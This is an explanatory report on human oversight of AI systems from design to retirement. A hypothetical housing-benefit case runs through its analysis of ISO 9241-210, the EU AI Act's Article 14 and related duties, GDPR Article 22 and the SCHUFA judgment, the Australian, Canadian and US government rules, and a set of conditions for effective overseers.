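# Human-centred evaluation of AI systems: human oversight from design to retirement

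## Human-centred design, human oversight and the AI lifecycle

Human-centred design means basing a system's design on an understanding of the people who use it or are affected by it, and testing it with them repeatedly. Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of its use. Laws, technical standards and ethical guidelines now call for both, from a system's first proposal to its retirement. An organisation can nominally provide oversight by assigning someone to monitor the system. The main difficulty in evaluating oversight is showing that this person reduces harm.

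In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for housing benefit. A software system reads her payslips and bank records and compares them with the eligibility rules. It recommends refusal because it has counted a one-off payment of back wages as regular monthly income, which makes her income look too high. A caseworker opens the file and must accept or change the recommendation. If he misses the mistake, she does not get help with her rent.

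The provider is the company that developed the system and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the benefits office, which uses the system in its own work. Both terms come from the EU AI Act, whose strictest duties for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" ones, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. The caseworker is a user. If the office has also assigned him to watch for and correct the system's mistakes, he is an overseer too. The claimant, to whom the outcome matters most, is neither a user nor an overseer.

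### What human-centred design involves

The main reference for human-centred design, ISO 9241-210, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), predates the present wave of AI. It is a minor revision of a 2010 edition, and ISO confirmed it as current in 2025. The standard covers interactive systems in general, including vending machines and banking software. It defines human-centred design as making systems more usable by focusing on how people will use them and applying findings from ergonomics and usability research.

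Usability here means the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness means accuracy and completeness. Efficiency relates the results to the time, effort and money used. The context of use includes the users, their goals and tasks, their resources, and their technical, physical, social and organisational surroundings. The same claims screen may therefore be usable for a specialist with half an hour per file but not for a temporary worker with four minutes. The drafters preferred "human-centred" to "user-centred" to include people who never use the software, such as the claimant.

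India adopted the full text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Ergonomics of Human-System Interaction* (2023). Its six principles are that designers work from an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments; users take part throughout; evaluation from the users' point of view drives the design; the process is iterative; the design covers the whole user experience; and the team combines several disciplines.

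The team applies the principles through four activities. It studies and describes the context of use, then writes user requirements that it can test later. The standard gives the example of requiring that 90% of intended users can divert a call to voicemail. A benefits office might require that nine in ten caseworkers can find the income record behind a recommendation within a minute. The team then produces designs, from paper sketches to working prototypes, and evaluates them against the requirements. If the results are poor, it returns to whichever earlier activity needs correcting, sometimes as far back as its description of the users.

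The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that designers who automate everything the technology can do, and leave the rest to people, are likely to produce an ineffective design. In the benefits office, the leftover task would be oversight. The caseworker would have to catch errors alongside his other work, in a role that nobody had designed.

Conformance with the standard is weaker evidence than it may sound. The standard requires the four activities but only recommends the six principles, and a developer can claim conformance after stating whether it followed the principles that apply. The standard also leaves health and safety largely to other documents. A claim of conformance is evidence about a design process, but does not show whether caseworkers notice wrong refusals.

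Outside ergonomics, "human-centred" has a looser meaning. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses "human-centric" to describe the political aim of making AI a tool that serves people and increases their well-being. Pyae (2025), in *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, collected 81 definitions, found no consensus among them, and asked 120 practitioners to rate the importance of 26 attributes on a seven-point scale. "Human values" had the highest mean, at 5.91. "Human control" averaged 5.38 with a wider spread of answers, and user involvement fell into a still lower tier. The survey was distributed through social media and email, so the exact ranking deserves little weight, but the results suggest that people can endorse human-centred AI while disagreeing about how much control humans should keep.

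### Testing with users and scoring a model

Developers commonly measure a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with known answers. For the benefits system, this might be 10,000 past claims decided by experts. Accuracy is the share of claims the model gets right. Precision is the share of its refusals that were correct, and recall is the share of claims deserving refusal that it refused. Desolda, Esposito and colleagues, in *Designing and Evaluating Human-Centred AI Systems*, treat such metrics as necessary and add three methods from human-computer interaction: inspection against design guidelines, usability tests, and studies in real settings. They caution that inspectors have few established guidelines made for AI.

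A benchmark measures the model's outputs, while a test with users measures what people achieve with the system in their own working conditions. ISO 9241-210 uses "verification" for comparing a system with its specified requirements and "validation" for establishing that it can do its intended job in its intended environment. A benchmark can verify that the model reaches a required accuracy, but it cannot validate the handling of claims because it includes no caseworker, queue of waiting files or claimant on the phone.

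The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends testing a prototype by having users carry out tasks with it instead of watching a demonstration. Expert inspection is quicker and cheaper than user testing, but it becomes less reliable the more the inspectors' knowledge differs from that of real users. Evaluation should also continue after installation, often with a follow-up six months to a year later, because some effects appear only with time. For example, a caseworker who opens every payslip in his first week may open very few by his ninth month, and a test before release would not detect this change.

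The same reasoning applies to explanations, which many developers add hoping to make oversight easier. Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, analysed 330 design principles from 35 papers and concluded that human-centred explainable AI is a design process, not a technique. For example, a panel listing the factors behind a refusal becomes human-centred when designers work out what a caseworker needs to know at that moment and watch caseworkers use the panel.

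### In the loop, on the loop, in command

European policy's vocabulary for oversight goes back to *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), non-binding guidance from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had convened. The group named three oversight arrangements, and the Commission set out their definitions in its own paper on the guidelines.

- Human in the loop means human intervention in every decision cycle of the system. The definition adds that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable". In the benefits office, a caseworker approves or decides each claim before anything happens.
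- Human on the loop means the capability to intervene during the system's design cycle and to monitor its operation. The system issues decisions, and a caseworker watches them and can step in.
- Human in command means the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it. The people in command may decide against using it at all. Here that power would lie with the head of the benefits agency or its board.

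These arrangements can coexist. A board can be in command of a system while caseworkers are in the loop on refusals and on the loop for approvals. According to the Commission paper, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are spatial metaphors that people apply inconsistently. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, whereas a person is on the loop if the process runs by default but they can prevent, modify or override the result. For example, if a caseworker goes home sick and the claim waits for him, he was in the loop. If the refusal letter goes out anyway, he was on the loop. Someone whose signature is compulsory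 is in the loop even when signing has become routine.

The timing of oversight also matters. Baum and Laux distinguish real-time monitoring, periodic review, and limits set in advance. Only a person who can act before a decision takes effect can protect this claimant. A weekly audit might find the back-pay error in time to protect next month's applicants, but her letter would already have been sent. A limit set in advance could allow the system to approve claims but never refuse them. Baum and Laux expect such limits to matter more for AI agents, which use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little direction between steps. An agent may act too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to correct it step by step.

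Baum and Laux also reject the view in the expert group's 2019 guidelines that a human in the loop is one way to achieve oversight. They hold that oversight is always the corrective role, so a caseworker who must click "approve" on every file does not become an overseer by clicking. The caseworker can both decide the claim and check the system, but these roles conflict because he is then inspecting a process he is part of. It seems best to keep the familiar labels for the arrangements and assess the quality of the checking separately, since the label does not determine it.

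### One scale of automation, or two dimensions

An older tradition ranks systems by how much the machine does alone. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reproduces the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and then informs the person automatically (7), only on request (8) or only if its program determines that it should (9). At level 10 it acts and ignores the person altogether.

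The scale is useful for describing a product, but it treats every step as the same kind of change. Baum and Laux point to the step from level 5, where the system acts only if a person approves, to level 6, where it acts unless the person intervenes. For an overseer, this is the largest change on the scale. An inattentive caseworker delays a payment at level 5 but lets a wrong refusal through at level 6.

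Shneiderman objects to placing human control and computer automation at opposite ends of a single line, because this implies that more automation always means less control and makes designers feel they must pick a point between the two. He treats them as independent dimensions instead. A piano combines low automation with high human control, which is what a pianist wants. An airbag or a pacemaker is highly automated and leaves the person almost no control, because nobody could react in time. Its safeguards therefore have to come from careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. For complex and poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman recommends aiming for high levels of both automation and control. A digital camera, for example, automates a great deal while the photographer still decides what to photograph and when.

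A benefits system of that kind might gather the records, calculate the entitlement and draft the letter. The caseworker would do little of the routine work himself, but he could see the source of every figure, correct the back payment, watch the result change, and hold the letter until he was satisfied.

Too much automation and too much human control can both be dangerous. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and its designers believed it could not fail. The manual did not mention it, and nobody trained pilots to switch to manual override. Excessive human control can also cause deaths, which is why some railways fit equipment that prevents drivers from taking curves too fast. The framework can guide designers, but placing a system in its "high control" corner is a claim about the system's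 users that still has to be tested with them.

Researchers also disagree about whether AI can be a collaborator. Shneiderman rejects describing computers as teammates because it blurs who is responsible. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, accepts AI as a possible collaborator as well as a tool, provided that people keep the leading role and ultimate authority. Both positions lead the evaluator to much the same question of whether the person with formal authority can use it in practice.

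### Six stages and who can oversee each

No single person can oversee a system through its whole life. The work divides into six stages, and different people hold the relevant information and powers at each stage. The table applies these stages to the benefits system.

| Stage | Who can oversee | What they can examine | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and requirements | The agency's board, with caseworkers and claimants' representatives | The problem, the alternatives, and who bears the cost of an error | Whether to have the system at all, and who will check what |
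| Data and model development | The provider's developers and data specialists | Past claims, their labels, and gaps in coverage | To correct, exclude or collect data, or to drop a model |
| Testing before release | Testers, with caseworkers doing realistic tasks | Errors by the model alone and by caseworkers using it | To release, repair or reject |
| Introduction into use | The agency's managers and trainers | Workload, training, access to the override, and unusual local cases | To limit, delay or widen use |
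| Operation | Frontline reviewers, and a separate team that studies patterns | Single claims; totals of errors, overrides and complaints | To change one decision; to adjust or suspend the system |
| Change or retirement | Provider and deployer, with the board | Effects of an update, and the office's dependence on the system | To accept a new version, return to an old one, or withdraw |

A developer examining the training data never meets a claimant, but might see that thousands of old records label back payments as monthly income, and could remove the error at its source. A tester can insert wrong outputs on purpose, known as seeded errors, to see whether caseworkers catch them. A frontline reviewer can correct one woman's claim but may not know that 400 others contain the same mistake. Board members see neither records nor files, but only they can cancel the project, and a later reviewer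 cannot make up for their failure to ask whether the system should exist.

The provider's and the deployer's stages also overlap. Baum and Laux describe the deployer's cycle of planning, use and inspection as running within the longer period in which the provider maintains the system. An update can therefore arrive while the deployer is using the system and require both organisations to test the system again.

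Much of what a reviewer can do once a system is in operation depends on choices made long before. The Australian government's *Statement 10*, on adopting a human-centred approach, requires agencies to define which situations a person must supervise, which the system must refer to a person for approval, and which should trigger a transfer of control. Agencies must also identify when a supervisor might lose attention and design the system to regain it.

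A checkpoint is a point in the lifecycle at which named people examine stated evidence and decide whether the system may continue. They must have the power to stop the project, and the evidence must be stated so that later reviewers can test the decision. ISO 9241-210 similarly requires planners to agree on milestones for human-centred work within the overall project, but a project can pass a milestone without anyone making a decision.

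### What "guaranteed" oversight can mean

When an organisation guarantees human oversight, it may be promising any of three things.

The weakest promise of human oversight is that a person is part of the process. A staff rota or a log of approvals is enough to prove it, and a caseworker who clicks through 200 refusals a day satisfies it.

A stronger promise is that the person can intervene, which requires information, time, skill and authority as well as the controls to do so. Baum and Laux include this in their definition of an overseer, who must be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene. An evaluator can test it by asking a caseworker to trace a figure, reverse a recommendation and stop a letter, under the normal workload and without penalty for slowness.

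The strongest promise of human oversight is that it reduces harm, and proving this requires comparing outcomes with and without the overseer. The two most important measures are the detection rate, which is the share of wrong AI outputs that the overseer catches, and the false override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects. Suppose a system handles 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. If a caseworker catches 30 of those errors but overturns 45 of the 900 correct recommendations, the office makes 115 wrong decisions, so the claimants as a group do worse even though he was present and able to intervene. Error counts only approximate harm, since a wrongful refusal may make a family lose its home while a small overpayment costs the agency a little money. Baum and Laux concede that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough" from which to derive a threshold.

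An able overseer may still fail to reduce harm because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Even a careful caseworker who has seen fifty sound recommendations in a row has some reason to trust the next one, and opening the payslip that would expose a mistake takes time. Xu lists the bias among the risks of generative AI, whose fluent, human-like output can strongly influence what people think and decide. Baum and Laux see a particular danger when the same person is both user and overseer, as in the benefits office. They suggest adding a structurally independent reviewer at a higher level and designing the system to show where the caseworker's judgement and an independent benchmark disagree.

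## What laws and standards require at each stage

The EU AI Act sets out a detailed legal duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, which would include the benefits office's software. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. It also covers tools for hiring, credit scoring, grading students, policing and asylum. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. These systems are high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment before sale.

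A provider may conclude that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for an assessment. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the conditions. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, and systems that profile people are never exempt. Software that recommends refusing a claim is unlikely to qualify for the exemption, but software that sorts payslips by date might, and the Act would then not require anyone to oversee it.

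### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 of the Act contains the human oversight duty. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text current to 27 July 2026, shows no changes from the summer 2026 amendments.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". It does not require anyone to oversee the design work itself.

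Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights during intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The paragraph emphasises risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider that knows its system misreads back payments should therefore correct the system rather than rely on caseworkers to catch the mistakes.

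Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the benefits office, a built-in measure might hold every refusal letter until a caseworker has opened the income record. A measure for the deployer might be to have a senior colleague re-examine a sample of refusals each week.

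Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the provider must make possible for the people assigned to oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The caseworker would need to know that the software handles irregular income badly.
- Remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.
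- Interpret the output correctly, using the available tools. If the screen shows a score of 0.9, the caseworker must know what the number measures.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For the benefits system, this might mean that claims wait in a queue and no letters go out.

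These abilities correspond to the promise that a person can intervene, but not to a promise that the person reduces harm, because the paragraph sets no minimum detection rate or limit on false overrides. The word "effectively" in paragraph 1 and the purpose stated in paragraph 2 support a more demanding reading, but neither gives a figure.

Paragraph 5 adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The term covers matching a crowd's faces against a watch list, but not checking that a traveller is the person named in her passport. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

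The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The Act's explanatory *Recital 73*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also makes the rule easier to satisfy. One of the two people may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system's logs to record their separate checks. These logs can show that two people confirmed a match, but not that the second person looked at the faces before agreeing.

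Article 26 of the EU AI Act also restricts how police use biometric identification systems on past recordings. When they search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must obtain authorisation within 48 hours from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions courts can review. An initial identification based on objective facts is exempt. The police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person solely on the basis of the system's output.

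### Awareness of automation bias and its prevention

The second ability in paragraph 4 concerns automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU provision that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. They argue that making overseers aware of automation bias differs from preventing it, and that the Act expressly requires only awareness.

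An earlier opinion of the European Parliament warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, referred to experiments, and called for safety by design and appropriate training "to overcome such automation bias". The final Act only requires that overseers can "remain aware" of this bias. A provider might therefore try to comply by adding a page to the manual and a warning on the screen. A caseworker could read both and answer every question about automation bias correctly, but still miss most of the system's wrong recommendations.

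Laux and Ruschemeier also find that the Act's duties do not match the causes of automation bias. The bias arises partly from the system's design, which the provider controls, and partly from individual, motivational and organisational factors, many of which the deployer controls. For example, a target of 200 files a day at the benefits office gives caseworkers a reason to accept recommendations quickly. Yet the Act places the duty to enable awareness of the bias on the provider alone. It also does not treat a design that encourages over-reliance as a reason to classify a system as high-risk.

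Enforcement would also be difficult. To prove that an overseer relied too much on the system, a regulator has to know what an unbiased decision would have been, which is hard or impossible to establish for many oversight decisions. Because paragraph 1 already requires effective oversight, Article 14 as a whole can reasonably be read to mean that a warning that changes nobody's behaviour is not enough, but the regulator would still face the same problem of proof. Seeded errors would help, since the tester knows the right answer in advance, but Article 14 does not mention them.

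Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards, the technical specifications that support the Act, should refer to the latest research on automation bias and human-AI interaction. They also ask whether the law should regulate the bias directly as a risk.

### The other duties along the lifecycle

Article 14 covers only part of a system's life. The table sorts the Act's other main duties into the six stages and shows where it expressly calls for human review.

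| Stage | Main duties | Explicit duty of human review |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and requirements | Provider identifies known and foreseeable risks (Article 9) | None |
| Data and model development | Provider examines data for bias, gaps and suitability (Article 10) | None for individual records or labels |
| Testing before release | Provider tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance (Article 9) and documents the oversight measures (Annex IV) | Responsible people sign the test reports |
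| Introduction into use | Deployer assigns overseers (Article 26); public bodies and some companies assess effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) | None for the oversight arrangement itself |
| Operation | Deployer monitors and, if necessary, suspends use (Article 26); provider collects performance data (Article 72) | Assigned people oversee the system, but need not review every decision |
| Change or retirement | Provider reassesses a substantially modified system (Article 43) | None for routine updates or planned retirement |

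Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's lifecycle. The provider must identify and evaluate risks, update the evaluation with data from actual use, and adopt measures against them. It must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those that remain. It must also supply information and, where appropriate, training. Someone must judge the remaining risk acceptable, but the article does not specify who.

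Article 9 refers to the whole lifecycle but covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. The provider must consider the deployer's expected training and context, but a benefits office's staffing seems to fall largely outside Article 9's scope. The article also does not require an agency's board to consider alternatives to an AI system or to ask claimants whether they want the system.

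Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers to examine how they collected and labelled their data, which assumptions they made, and where gaps or biases could cause harm. It does not require a person to inspect a sample of labels, so an automated check might satisfy the text.

Before release, the provider must test the system and assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation. The law does not expressly require it to test the system together with the people who will oversee it. For most Annex III systems, including the benefits software, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the requirements. In this assessment, it verifies its own quality management, documentation and development process. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can require an outside assessment body.

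When the benefits agency introduces the system, Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) considers these duties limited, because assigning competent people is the deployer's only explicit oversight obligation and the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to building complex oversight mechanisms. What the agency has to do therefore depends largely on what the provider writes. The agency must check every refusal a second time if the instructions require it, but has considerable freedom if they only recommend "appropriate review".

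The Act originally required all providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since the 2026 amendments, they need only take measures to help staff develop it. The stricter requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent remains.

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It excludes systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure. The benefits agency would have to describe:

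- how, how long and how often it will use the system;
- which groups of people the system will probably affect, and the specific risks to them;
- how it will implement human oversight;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The agency then notifies the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. In similar cases the agency may reuse an earlier assessment, and since the amendments it may incorporate relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment. The assessment is the best opportunity the Act gives a public body to reconsider a system, but it comes late, possibly after the agency has signed a contract. The agency also has to describe only the oversight, without providing evidence that it works.

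During operation, the deployer must monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell claimants that it is using a high-risk system. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. *Regulating AI Agents* describes this monitoring as passive, because the deployer observes the system and acts when a risk appears. The paper adds that the abilities in Article 14 depend on a form of control that is hard to establish over AI agents.

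Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Since human oversight (Article 14) is one of these requirements, Article 72 seems to offer the strongest legal basis for measuring oversight after release. A provider could compare how often caseworkers override the software in different offices and investigate any office where they never do. But it may lack the data, because deployers only have to send information "where relevant" and the Act does not expressly require logs of overrides. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match.

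Changes to a system trigger fewer duties than its release. A substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, requires a new conformity assessment. A deployer that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties. A smaller update that makes the software's refusals more persuasive might not count as substantial, although it could lower the detection rate. The Act provides for withdrawing or recalling unsafe systems, but these articles set no procedure for retiring a system that has reached the end of its use. An agency could switch off the software without checking whether its caseworkers can still assess a claim unaided.

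Voluntary schemes are also weaker at the early stages. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (2026) examined trust and quality marks in an OECD catalogue and found that they concentrate on testing, validation and deployment but give less attention to planning, design and data. So an organisation cannot assume that a trust mark will make up for the law's weakness at those stages.

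### When the duties begin

None of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 27 yet applies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Legislators adopted the regulation on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force later that month, days before the original August 2026 deadline.

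The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated on 21 October 2026, gives the same dates. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

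The duties apply to systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers all copies of a type and model, so a company could first sell a hiring tool in November 2027 and still sell the same design in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. If the benefits agency installed its software before December 2027 and left the design unchanged, its claimants might wait until August 2030 for the protection of Article 14.

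The amendments also let the Commission limit the Act's requirements for some Annex I products, including human oversight under Article 14, where product safety law already offers equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027 and publish guidance on post-market monitoring, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. This guidance could encourage providers to collect override data, which the Act does not expressly require.

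### The draft European standard on oversight

Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The planned standard for Article 14 is prEN 18229-3. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. DIN says the document is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and is not specific to any sector.

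The public table of contents of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows which subjects the framework covers, but not how strict its requirements are.

The draft connects oversight with risk management. Its headings include identifying risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", and selecting and documenting measures. One heading covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, which Article 14 does not address directly. Others cover "overload and conflict" and the review of oversight assignments. The drafters therefore seem to see the overseer's time and workload as part of the design problem.

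It divides oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. If these terms have their ordinary meanings, a retrospective review would come too late for the housing claimant, but an alert about her unusual income might come in time. A separate part covers measures that the deployer implements, including limits on the remaining risk.

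The draft's section on automation bias has one heading for awareness and another for testing, the distinction that Laux and Ruschemeier draw. The testing heading goes beyond the wording of Article 14. The two parts together take up less than a page, and the headings do not show whether testing is compulsory, who takes part or what result counts as a pass.

The draft also gives separate headings to four functions that an overseer may need: disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it, and moving the system to a safe state. Article 14 mentions the first three in a single phrase. Separating them is useful because a system may support one function and not another. For example, a caseworker may be able to ignore a recommendation on the screen but have no way to reverse a refusal once the payment system has processed it.

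For remote biometric identification, the table of contents lists technical ways to prevent unreviewed outputs, mechanisms to keep reviewers independent, and reviewers' competence. The heading on independence is relevant because, under the two-person rule, the second reviewer may simply copy the first.

ISO/IEC 42105 offers guidance on human oversight of AI systems. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists it as a draft international standard, with a comment period that ended on 16 February 2026. Because it is guidance, following it would not by itself give a provider the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. In the meantime, organisations can consult non-binding guidance from Spain's AI supervisor and the European Data Protection Supervisor.

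### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and already gives the housing claimant some protection. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

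Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a human took part in the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether people can oversee the system effectively. Baum and Laux read the GDPR's wording as requiring a human in the loop, which rubber-stamping might satisfy. They think well-designed oversight by a human on the loop may protect people better. European data protection authorities have tried to rule out rubber-stamping by issuing guidance that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

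The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision.

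The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, there would be a gap in protection, because the applicant could not obtain the relevant information from SCHUFA and the lender would not have it.

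The judgment makes the behaviour of the person at the end of the process legally important. If caseworkers in the benefits office accept nearly every recommended refusal, a claimant could argue that the decisions are in effect automated. That argument may fail, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations and the Court set no numerical threshold. A high acceptance rate may also mean only that the recommendations are correct. Still, an agency will be in a better position if it has records of what its caseworkers checked, and not just their signatures.

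In September 2025 the Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide body of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI. The resolution treats the reviewer's authority, knowledge and resources as relevant to whether oversight is meaningful. It is not binding, but the authorities that adopted it also enforce national privacy laws.

### Australia, Canada and the United States

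Three governments outside the EU have written rules for their own use of AI. Unlike the AI Act, these rules do not cover private employers or banks, but some are more specific about when a person must act.

Australia's technical standard for government AI follows the lifecycle most closely. Its stages run from design, data and training through evaluation and deployment to monitoring and decommissioning, so retirement has its own tasks. Under Statement 10, agencies decide where a person must supervise or approve, whereas the AI Act largely leaves this to the provider.

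Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases the human role on a system's potential impact. Before using a system, a federal department completes a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. At the two lower levels, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, where the effects are difficult or impossible to reverse, a person must make the final decision. The rule is clearer than Article 14 and easy for an auditor to check, but it guarantees only that a human takes part in the decision.

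In the United States, a memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21 of April 2025, governs federal agencies' use of AI. It classifies AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision should have access to a timely human review and an appeal. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet these minimum practices, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

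## Theory of when an overseer reduces risk

The EU AI Act calls for effective oversight and the American memorandum for suitable oversight, but neither gives a test for it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a team from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to do that.

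### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Their answer is that an overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

An overseer has causal power when they can actually change the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives them no such power, and neither does an objection form that nobody reads. How much power is enough depends on the setting. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of software that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider.

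Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. The knowledge need not be perfect. The housing caseworker lacks epistemic access if his screen shows only "income above limit" and not the payslip with the back payment. He could then reverse the refusal but would see no reason to.

Self-control means that the overseer can choose a course of action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who lacks it because their job, watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect. A reflex can still count as self-control, as when an overseer hits the stop button milliseconds before a robot injures a worker.

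An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees a university admissions system might have the power, knowledge and self-control to oversee it well, but use them to override the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. A more common problem is a conflict between roles. For example, a hiring manager who must both correct unfairness and invite only the best candidates has a reason to leave unfairness uncorrected if correcting it means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

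According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold. On a common philosophical account, a person who meets the first three is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. It would therefore be unfair to hold the caseworker responsible for a mistake that his screen hid from him.

The definition is nearly circular because it requires "sufficient" power and knowledge, which in practice means enough to reduce the risk in question. The wording is deliberately vague because contexts differ and effectiveness comes in degrees. As a result, the conditions are useful for diagnosing a failure but cannot predict success. A manager could judge that a caseworker meets all four conditions, and the caseworker could still miss most wrong refusals.

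To support diagnosis, Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder overseers, and group them under the system's design, the person and the working environment. Training is the only one they expect to help with all four conditions. Time pressure can remove causal power as well as knowledge, for instance if the option to override disappears after a split second. Accountability can help or hinder. Overseers who must justify their actions may pay closer attention, but if they have to file a report after every override, they may let a doubtful recommendation stand.

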